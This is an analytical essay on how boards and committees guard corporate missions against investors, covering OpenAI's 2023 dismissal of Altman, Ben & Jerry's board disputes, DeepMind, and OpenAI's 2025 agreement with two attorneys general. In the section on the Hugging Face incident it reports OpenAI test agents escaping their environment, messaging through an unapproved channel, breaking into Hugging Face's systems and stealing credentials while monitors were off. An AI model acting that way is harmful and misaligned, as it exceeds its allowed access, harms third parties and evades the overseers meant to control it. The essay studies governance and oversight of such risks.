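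Critics can exaggerate the loss, because OpenAI always judged for itself whether the Charter's conditions had been met. Still, employees and regulators can ask about even a vague promise, and the company has to give some reason for not acting on it. Uncertainty about the technology justifies revising the two-year window or the 50% probability, but it doesn't justify leaving out whether the mission comes before investors' returns, which doesn't depend on how AI develops. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to state in its first annual report on the mission whether it still stands by the promise and how it has prepared to keep it.

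## What happened when boards meant to protect a mission opposed investors?

A mission guardian is a board, trust or committee that has no financial stake in a company and has the power to protect its mission against its investors. OpenAI's nonprofit directors had unusually complete power of this kind, since investors had agreed in writing that they might lose everything. The directors used their strongest power when they dismissed the chief executive, but they had to take him back within five days.

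### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, its chair; Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. These six were the nonprofit's only members, so any four of them could remove a colleague from the board as well as from his job. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman from both. Brockman resigned in protest.

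The directors needed nobody's consent for the decision. Microsoft, which had committed up to $13bn to OpenAI, learned of it only minutes before the announcement. Fried and Reiter recount that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One of them replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. The director was probably right legally, because the nonprofit's purpose did not require OpenAI to survive.

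The board's public explanation was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this made it harder for the directors to do their job. They gave no examples, so staff and investors had to guess what he had done.

The dismissal also put in doubt a planned purchase of employees' shares, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued OpenAI at about $86bn. Thrive and other investors campaigned for Altman's return. On 19 November the board instead named Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. He replaced Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had held the interim post for two days.

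Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and it offered jobs to anyone who wanted to follow them. It already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

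On 22 November the board gave in. Altman became chief executive again, though he did not regain his board seat until March 2024. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined. Microsoft got the right to send an observer to board meetings. The share sale went ahead early the next year.

The letter is poor evidence of how many employees admired Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, later testified that she signed because she feared that everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Others had a financial reason to sign because they had shares to sell. Once most of their colleagues seemed ready to leave, even employees who agreed with the board had little reason to stay.

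### Was the dispute about safety?

Some evidence supports a common account of these events, in which directors worried about dangerous AI tried to stop a chief executive who was selling it too fast. Fried and Reiter cite press reports that directors thought Altman was commercialising products hastily, and that he had clashed with Toner over a research paper that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

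More of the evidence points to a loss of trust. The board's statement did not mention safety, and Shear wrote within days that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about it. In March 2024, the law firm WilmerHale, which the new board had hired to review the episode, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. That finding deserves somewhat less weight because the new board had replaced Altman's critics and OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

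Sworn testimony became available in 2026 through *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit over the organization's move away from its nonprofit origins. CBS News reported that Toner attributed Altman's dismissal to "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than to a single cause. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo in 2023 describing a "consistent pattern of lying" and accusing Altman of setting executives against one another. He had been thinking about such concerns for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Murati complained that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

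Altman disputed this. He testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, and attributed some of the conflict to misunderstandings. Quartz (2026) reported that he also called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the directors had given him hardly any justification.

All these witnesses had something to defend, and Sutskever and Murati had by then founded companies that compete with OpenAI. But Sutskever wrote his memo before the dismissal, so at least that part of the explanation predates it.

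Honesty and safety are hard to separate completely. Toner said in a 2024 interview that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release only afterward. Directors cannot supervise safety, or much else, if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them. They most likely dismissed Altman to protect their ability to oversee him, not to stop a particular model. An ordinary board might have dismissed a chief executive for the same reason, although it would probably have spoken to its largest investor first.

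### Ben & Jerry's independent board

The other well-documented conflict of this kind involves ice cream. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with authority over part of the business. Nine of the 11 seats were for directors who chose their own successors and whom Unilever could not remove. The contracts that Fried and Reiter examined divided responsibility like this:

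| Subject | Who had authority |
|---|---|
| The company's historical social mission | The independent board had "primary responsibility" |
| The essential integrity of the brand | The board, which could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with it |
| Charitable giving | The board |
| Finance, operations and everything else | Unilever, through a chief executive it appointed |

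This priority applies only within a limited domain. For two decades, the board and Unilever kept their disagreements private. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont.

The public conflict began over Israel, where the businessman Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream under licence since the late 1980s. His sales included Israeli settlements in the West Bank. In July 2021 the board decided that sales in the occupied territories conflicted with the company's values, and Ben & Jerry's announced it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", against the board's wishes, and the board publicly disowned that statement the same day.

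Both sides could cite the contracts, because a licence is both a commercial operation and a use of the trademark. Fried and Reiter think the board overstepped. The historical mission concerned subjects such as sustainable farming and charity, and the company's articles called it "nonpartisan". But the agreement allowed the mission's objectives to evolve and gave the board a say over licences. The contracts ranked the goals fairly clearly within each domain, but the parties disagreed about which domain the decision fell in.

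The announcement hurt Unilever, though it is hard to know how much. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111m of its shares. Unilever's market value also fell by almost $10bn in a short period, but the company published disappointing financial results around the same time. Fried and Reiter also count the chief executive's later departure among the consequences, but the Reuters headline they cite for it instead mentions a failed deal with the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor.

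In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him permanent rights to the business in Israel and the West Bank under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. The board sued within days and, according to Fortune (2022), argued that the founders had insisted on explicit protection for the brand. The board and Unilever settled that December. Unilever agreed to pay $5m to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent, and later promised $2m a year to support Palestinian almond farmers. The two sides soon disagreed over which groups qualified, and an arbitrator sided with Unilever. In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had missed payments and censored statements about Gaza. Unilever denied censoring the company.

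In December 2025 Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, which amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit on directors. The limit applied retroactively and removed Mittal and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that by late January only two of the eight board members remained, both linked to the parent company. Although the owner could not dismiss the independent directors, it could change the rules on who was eligible to serve, at least until a court decided otherwise.

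Magnum has presented the changes as ordinary good governance and accused Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is suing both companies for defamation. In FoodNavigator's *Unilever faces defamation suit from former Ben & Jerry's chair* (2026), she called it "inverted logic" to claim that the board had to change for the mission to survive, since protecting the mission was the board's whole purpose. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charitable arm, joined the board's lawsuit in March 2026 after its funding stopped, as Marrow reported in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*.

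On 21 August 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. Stempel reports in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* that Castel read the merger agreement as barring both the independent directors and the foundation from suing on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments for themselves. *Social Mission Impossible*, a 2024 law review article, had argued that the two-tier structure left the mission exposed to an unchecked parent company. The ruling supports that view because it limits the board's ability to enforce its powers when the owner ignores them.

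Five days later Ben & Jerry's (2026) announced three new independent directors with backgrounds in civil rights and social justice, and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Co-founder Ben Cohen argued that the appointments were improper (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). He and the other founder, Jerry Greenfield, have since explored moving the company into employee ownership, but Magnum would have to agree and says the brand is not for sale (Mint, *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*). Cohen was still campaigning against Magnum in December (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*).

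Ben & Jerry's still speaks out on political issues. In Food Processing's *Ben & Jerry’s Shows its New Social Activism* (2026), its spokesperson cited recent criticism of the Trump administration and a flavour with an anti-authoritarian theme. The harder test will be whether the new directors ever oppose Magnum on something that costs it money.

### Why DeepMind never got a guardian

Google bought DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, in 2014. The founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale, but Google never disclosed who sat on it. The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. In May 2021, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that one of their proposals was a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. They reasoned that no single company should control such powerful technology.

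Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff in April 2021 that Google had ended the talks. A review board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the laboratory's work instead. Such a board can raise objections, but its members answer to the company whose decisions they review.

DeepMind had little bargaining power by then. It lost £477m in 2019, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1bn of its debt the same year. Google owned DeepMind outright and had no obvious reason to give up control of research it was paying for. Ben & Jerry's founders had negotiated their board before they sold, when the buyer still needed their agreement, whereas DeepMind's founders had obtained only a vague promise before their sale. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, which made a later separation even harder.

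DeepMind had no public crisis like OpenAI's, but that is weak evidence about which arrangement was safer, because nobody outside Google can tell which projects, if any, an independent board would have stopped.

### Can guardians do too much?

Critics of mission guardians usually expect them to do too little and gradually give in to investors and staff. Fried and Reiter warn of the opposite danger, that guardians may spend investors' money on a course that doesn't even help the mission, with nobody able to stop them. Investors cannot replace these "agents without principals", as Fried and Reiter call them, and nobody can reward them for good results because "benefiting humanity" has no agreed measure.

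Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble." They know of three companies where guardians can override investors and where mission and profit conflicted sharply from the start: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They find double trouble at the first two. The directors of Ben & Jerry's wanted to end sales in the occupied territories, but Zinger got the right to sell there forever. OpenAI's directors thought Altman was unsafe, but he stayed and most of them left. Sutskever and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded leaders, later left too.

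They don't expect the same trouble at Novo Nordisk, whose foundation depends on the company's profits, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit, to fulfil its purpose, may have to stop the company from earning money.

The paper's advice is mainly for investors, who should be wary of guardians they can't remove. Fried and Reiter favour a "kill switch" like Anthropic's, although they accept that it weakens the guardians when the public needs them. They advise regulators not to rely on companies to appoint guardians voluntarily. Guardians at only one or two companies would do little good, because competitors would take up whatever profitable projects the guardians refused. Fried and Reiter don't claim to know whether society is better off with OpenAI's guardians. Fried discloses serving as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

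The argument is right that good intentions don't make a guardian competent. The OpenAI directors prepared badly for a reaction they could have predicted, and no one could have made them prepare better. But the claim that both boards achieved the opposite of what they wanted is too strong. Zinger would presumably have kept selling ice cream even if the Ben & Jerry's board had done nothing. His deal excluded the brand's English name, though Unilever may have chosen that itself, and the board won promises of several million dollars for causes it supported. Fried and Reiter attribute that money to "hold-up power", which is fair from Unilever's side, but the directors would count it as progress.

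OpenAI's investors narrowly avoided disaster, and the company's valuation had risen about tenfold by March 2026. The harm to safety is also uncertain. Sutskever left six months after the dismissal and founded Safe Superintelligence, so his departure may not have made AI development as a whole less safe. If the directors acted mainly because they no longer trusted Altman, his return defeated their purpose but did not show that they had misunderstood the mission. Fried and Reiter reply that the result was the same whatever the motive. Fried was milder in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). He said that the directors' action had backfired, but that he was not calling them bad people or saying they had done the wrong thing.

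Guardians can also influence a company without any public conflict. In the invented release decision, option A earns $400m and the safer option B earns $250m. If managers see more than a 37.5% chance that the guardians will block A and leave the company with nothing, B earns more on average, so they choose B and outsiders see only an ordinary product launch. The Waterbury factory may be a real example of such influence, though the only account of it comes from the board. The twenty years without public conflict at Ben & Jerry's could mean that its guardians were effective, or equally that they seldom asked for anything expensive.

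Three companies are also a very small sample. If only 30% of such arrangements ended badly, a sample of three would still contain two or more failures about a fifth of the time. Fried and Reiter acknowledge this limitation and say that guardians might work indefinitely elsewhere. Their evidence shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often.

### Power over people who can leave

The legal right to dismiss Altman gave OpenAI's directors control over his position and the company, but not over what made the company valuable. Under California law, employers generally cannot stop staff from joining a competitor. Microsoft had the computing power and the money, and its licence meant a new team would not have to start from nothing.

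Holding firm until OpenAI collapsed might have served the mission if the work had then stopped. But with Microsoft's offer open, most of the same people would probably have continued it under Altman, at a company where nobody was charged with protecting the mission. So even a director who cared nothing about investors could reasonably have preferred to take Altman back. Sutskever testified that he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed.

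Ben & Jerry's employees did not need to leave, because they already reported to a chief executive chosen by the owner. The independent board had authority over the mission but depended on the owner's staff to publish its statements and on the owner's money to fund its donations. The board also didn't control the factories or the brand, which it could not have lost through a walkout as it could a research team.

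Dismissal works differently when the valuable assets stay with the company. In 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced much of the board of the drug maker Novo Nordisk, and the decision held. The company kept its factories and patents, and other investors also stood to gain if the new board did better.

The guardians of an AI developer's mission could strengthen their position before a crisis. They could line up a successor, gather evidence they can publish, and make sure no single investor supplies all the computing power. They could also time a decision to avoid threatening a share sale, although in an emergency they might have to act sooner. These steps would not stop researchers from leaving, and Fried and Reiter expect the risk of departures to make OpenAI's current directors cautious about halting a project.

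In a 2024 article quoted by Time, Toner and McCauley concluded from their defeat that self-regulation would be unenforceable under the pressure of "immense profit incentives" and that governments had to take an active role. A rule that applied to Microsoft as well as OpenAI would have left the departing staff with fewer places to continue work that the board wanted to stop.

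## What did OpenAI's 2025 agreement with two attorneys general change?

State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and holds assets in California. Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California could therefore have gone to court to stop OpenAI from restructuring. In October 2025 they agreed not to object. In return, OpenAI made about 20 promises about who controls the company and when its mission comes before investors' returns.

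### From separation to partial control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new public benefit corporation run the whole business and that the nonprofit hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority stockholder. OpenAI had a strong reason to change because, as Ebrahim noted in Mint, the $6.6bn it raised from investors in late 2024 would become debt unless it converted to a more conventional company with uncapped returns.

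In May 2025, OpenAI revised the plan to keep the nonprofit in control, but still planned to remove the profit caps. Jennings's announcement, reprinted in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Before the deal closed, OpenAI also said that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100bn and that the mission would always guide safety decisions.

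The restructuring closed on 28 October. In a statement the next month, Not For Private Gain compared the result with the earlier arrangements:

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission before profit | In all decisions | No; at best a balancing duty | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the company | None | Appoints directors; approval right on safety and security |
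| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30bn | 26%, or about $130bn, plus a warrant |

The coalition called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first proposal, but still contrary to the charitable mission. Both judgements are reasonable, because the attorneys general kept much of what OpenAI had planned to remove but left the nonprofit with less than it had before.

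### What the nonprofit got for the profit cap

Whether the Foundation made a good trade depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Suppose the old caps would have let all investors and staff together receive at most C, and OpenAI eventually pays out a total of V. Ignoring its small ordinary stake, the nonprofit would have received V − C under the old rules, or nothing if V was below C. With 26% of the shares it receives 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when

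V = C / 0.74 ≈ 1.35C.

If the caps had totalled $1tn, a $1.2tn payout would have given the nonprofit $200bn under the old rules and would give it $312bn under the new ones. A $10tn payout would have given it $9tn under the old rules and would give it $2.6tn under the new ones. The exact figures are uncertain because OpenAI has never published the real caps and new share issues have already reduced the 26%. But the nonprofit clearly gained money if payouts are ordinary and gave up most of its claim to extremely large ones, which were the reason for having a cap.

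The warrant returns some of that claim by giving the Foundation additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would take growth of about 17% a year. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed and might bias its decisions about releasing models. The concern is fair but probably secondary, since the Foundation already benefits from the company's growth through its $130bn stake, and its directors don't receive the money.

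### The terms and their gaps

Bonta's side of the deal is a memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) and OpenAI both signed. Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection" with nearly identical terms, apart from California's provisions on keeping OpenAI's headquarters in the state. These are the main ones:

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
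| Safety and security issues | The company's directors consider only the mission | Which issues these are |
| Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits | Its full powers, which are in an unpublished board document from September 2024 |
| SSC chair | Sits only on the Foundation's board, but may attend the company's board meetings | Whether other members may sit on both |
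| Company directors | The Foundation alone appoints them | How far stockholders may remove them |
| Second nonprofit-only director | In place within one year | Any further separation of the boards |
| Independent directors | A majority of the company's board | The company's board decides who is independent |
| Resources | The company provides the Foundation with the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge | How much the Foundation will ask for |
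| Public report | At least yearly, showing progress toward the mission | The first date, and most of the contents |

The mission-only rule is also in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, so it is not only a promise to the two attorneys general. The rule relies on a section of Delaware law that lets a certificate limit a board's usual authority. The SSC's right to approve the company's safety and security actions comes from a contract between the Foundation and the company. OpenAI must give Bonta a copy of the contract but has not published it.

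The Foundation has slightly less power over the company's directors than OpenAI described. The memorandum applies the word "sole" only to the power to appoint directors, whereas Transformer reported that the Foundation had the "sole power" to appoint and remove them. According to Not For Private Gain's reading of the certificate, stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

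That would be difficult. If every share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against the removal, about 90% of the other votes would have to support it. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. Still, the possibility of removal gives directors a reason to avoid annoying investors.

The attorneys general also get notice of some major changes. The Foundation must notify Bonta at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control or a change to the company's mission. The memorandum gives him no veto, so he would have to use that time to negotiate or prepare a lawsuit. The memorandum lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it, so a future attorney general could release OpenAI from it.

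### Who decides that a question is about safety?

OpenAI's mission-only rule applies only to safety and security issues, so its effect depends on what counts as one. On other matters, directors have their ordinary duty to balance interests. The agreements define "safety and security issues" only by saying that they include everything members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role. So once the committee takes up a question, its members must not consider stockholders' interests.

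The committee can therefore classify a decision as a safety matter, but only if it knows about the decision. Managers decide what goes to the company's board, and the committee's chair is entitled to see whatever the board sees. If managers make a decision on their own, the board and the committee may not learn of it. If the committee and the company disagreed about a borderline case, they would have to interpret the approval contract, which outsiders cannot read. The Foundation could also replace the company's directors, but that would be a drastic response to a disagreement over a definition.

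Many decisions affect safety without looking like safety decisions. A launch date promised to customers determines how many weeks are left for testing. A lower price brings more users, some of whom will misuse the model. Computing power used to serve customers is not available for safety research. By the time the SSC reviews the finished model, the company may already have spent the money and announced the date, making it much harder to delay the release than it would have been earlier.

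Suppose the developer in the invented release example could spend $100m on monitoring that would cut the risk of an accident from releasing to everyone from 1% to 0.7%. If an accident would cost the public $50bn, the monitoring prevents $150m of expected harm. The board could follow the certificate whether it treated this as a safety issue or a budget question. If it treats the spending as a safety issue, it should approve it, unless the money would do more for the mission elsewhere. If it treats the spending as a budget question, it may weigh the $100m as a loss to investors and refuse.

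Almost everything an AI developer does affects safety somehow, so a broad reading of the rule would cover even the budget, the price and the launch date. That reading would put the mission first nearly everywhere, a priority OpenAI gave up in the restructuring. A narrow reading would cover little more than the final decision to release. The SSC's written role supports a reading between these two, since it includes safety practices in "model development and deployment." That wording plausibly covers training and internal tests but not prices.

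Not For Private Gain regrets that the rule does not explicitly cover other decisions where profit and mission conflict, such as lobbying. It has also asked OpenAI whether the SSC reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions it thinks the rule covers.

Money can still influence decisions inside the domain. Directors must not consider stockholders' financial interests, but they can consider whether the company will have enough revenue to pursue its mission. A director who argues that the mission needs the revenue may be sincere and even correct, but an outsider would struggle to tell this argument from concern about the share price.

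### Two delays and a small committee

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power is the testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that its requests for more information had caused delays on other occasions. He reported no resistance from the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) quoted the testimony in a review of the agreement's first year and found it encouraging.

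The two requested delays are some evidence against an early criticism. When the restructuring closed, Public Citizen's Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business. But the reasons for the delays, their lengths and their dates are not public. The committee already had its powers in September 2024, so one or both delays could predate the agreement. The absence of resistance also doesn't show that the company would accept an expensive delay, since these two may have cost it very little.

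The committee also seems to have few people to help it. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to support oversight of the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". If the committee is short of help, the Foundation could do more to provide it. The Foundation expected to invest at least $1bn in its programmes over the following year, so it could afford to hire engineers. The company must also provide the staff the Foundation reasonably requests, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if they disagree.

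### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models, its AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. They copied private code and stole credentials. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack.

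*Not For Private Gain* reconstructed the decisions before the attack, mostly from OpenAI's own reports. The agents had been exchanging messages through an unapproved channel since May. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required." Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests three days later. The automated monitors that check a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour did not run on these tests.

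The SSC's clearest power, to halt a release, did not apply here because the models were still inside the company. Its authority over development practices might have let it order better monitoring or stop the tests. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs in June and early July. After the incident, OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation.

Not For Private Gain rates the company "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, partly because of this incident. The word "potentially" matters because the rule governs which interests directors consider and does not set a standard of care. Engineers can leave a monitor off through haste or misjudgement without any director thinking about investors. If managers accepted weak monitoring to save time or money, and directors approved that for investors' benefit, the directors broke the rule.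 If the directors never heard about it, the rule could not have affected the decision.

The public record also does not establish whether the SSC required OpenAI's pause in training after the incident or managers decided on it themselves.

### From the California inquiry to a lawsuit

Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions he secured ensured "safety will be prioritized". In September 2026, he opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident. The department's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena in early October, as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity risks at OpenAI.

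On 16 November Bonta sued the Foundation and the company. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are incidents the company reported, not confirmed attacks.

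OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

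Bonta brought the case under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which also apply to companies that have no nonprofit. He did not need the memorandum to sue, and his case is probably easier than one that would require him to prove that a director considered stockholders' interests. The money at stake may be modest. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the requested penalty of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants would total $400,000. A court could count violations very differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up related profits and change its practices.

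The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Under the memorandum, senior company staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations. If the accusation is accurate, those meetings did not give Bonta the information he needed. The suit also names the Foundation, though any penalty it pays would come out of charitable assets.

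### Eleven directors, nine of them on both boards

When OpenAI restructured, Kolter was the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a financial company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

The OpenAI Foundation appointed the second nonprofit-only director, Paul Christiano, on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems follow human intentions, and later founded a nonprofit working on the same problem. He joined the SSC and can attend the company's board meetings but not vote. He also advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

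The memorandum calls for "at least one current" director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" meant someone already on the board in October 2025, a newcomer would not qualify. The *OpenAI Report Card* comes from critics who wrote to Bonta in May 2026 about weak safeguards for independent oversight, but it accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement. The critics suspect OpenAI timed the appointment for publicity after the Hugging Face incident. Even if they are right, Christiano's expertise is directly relevant to the committee's work, and the Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

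The Foundation now has 11 directors, nine of whom make up the company's entire board. Those nine could outvote the other two, Kolter and Christiano, on anything, including whether to dismiss the company's directors. Apart from Kolter and Christiano, every member of the SSC must sit on both boards. When directors on both boards discuss a release, they may consider investors' interests in its commercial terms when acting for the company, but not when acting for the Foundation. OpenAI must train them every year to keep these duties separate, but the company's own compliance officer gives the training, with help from outside lawyers.

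One advantage of overlapping boards is that directors who attend both sets of meetings know what the company is planning. The directors in 2023 complained that they could not get accurate information. But the chair's observation rights give him much of that information without making him responsible for the company's returns, so OpenAI could have more nonprofit-only directors and still keep them informed.

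Business ties also complicate the directors' position. Not For Private Gain reported that six of the ten directors who served before Christiano joined had commercial links to OpenAI or its market. According to the Report Card, OpenAI signed a $20bn contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the agreement, while Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras. Those shares do not prove that the contract was bad for OpenAI. But buying computing power affects safety indirectly, and a board can classify it as ordinary business.

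### Competing assessments of the first year

OpenAI describes the arrangement much more favourably than its critics do. When the restructuring closed, OpenAI called it "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today" and said that the mission and commercial success would advance together. Taylor has said that Christiano's appointment will strengthen the SSC's oversight. OpenAI's claim to have the strongest governance is hard to test, but few companies have given a committee with a charitable duty the formal authority to stop their main product.

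The Report Card gives OpenAI credit for meeting the minimum requirements of nonprofit control, "but not the intent". It argues that expecting directors with seats on both boards to put the mission ahead of profit was never realistic. Its criticism of safety staffing is less careful. It states that OpenAI has dissolved four internal safety groups since the restructuring, but according to its own longer explanation, this happened over roughly two years and included the Superalignment team, which OpenAI broke up in 2024, before the restructuring.

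Law professor Maroussia Lévesque makes a wider claim in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), which compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest", whatever their legal form. The pressure to raise capital is real, and the restructuring itself supports her argument, but "any" goes too far. OpenAI paused valuable training in August and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and both decisions had some cost.

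Critics at Not For Private Gain made the most detailed assessment, reviewing 20 of the agreement's terms in September 2026. From public evidence, they could confirm that OpenAI had complied with only five. They rated it "presumed compliant" on eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise, and found possible violations of three: the mission-only rule, the resources for the Foundation and the independence of the company's directors. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due, and Christiano's appointment soon settled one of those.

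### The first mission report

The annual report should fill some of these gaps. Delaware does not require a public benefit corporation to report publicly, so the duty to publish one comes from the agreement with the attorneys general. OpenAI had published no report by early September 2026, and none seems to have appeared by early December.

That may not be a breach, because the memorandum requires reports "at least annually" without setting a date for the first. OpenAI could argue that it may complete a full calendar year and publish in early 2027, although Not For Private Gain expected the report around the first anniversary of the restructuring, in late October. The memorandum also requires the reports to "demonstrate" progress toward the mission, which encourages a list of achievements more than an account of conflicts.

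Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to define "safety and security", describe when the SSC intervened and what staff it has, and explain how the directors handle their two roles. It has also asked whether the Foundation's powers would survive a public share offering, which OpenAI has told employees to expect in 2027 or sooner. Some answers could reveal security weaknesses or commercial plans, so OpenAI may have good reasons to withhold details. It could still publish the dates of the two delays Kolter described, which would at least show whether the committee has formally delayed a model since the agreement took effect.

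## Who decides between mission and profit at Anthropic?

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its amended prospectus, as quoted by Financial Express, describes a balance between "the pecuniary interests of our stockholders", the interests of people the company affects and the public benefit. Directors must consider all three, and the public benefit does not outrank the others. Anthropic has no rule like OpenAI Group's, which requires directors to consider only the mission in safety and security decisions.

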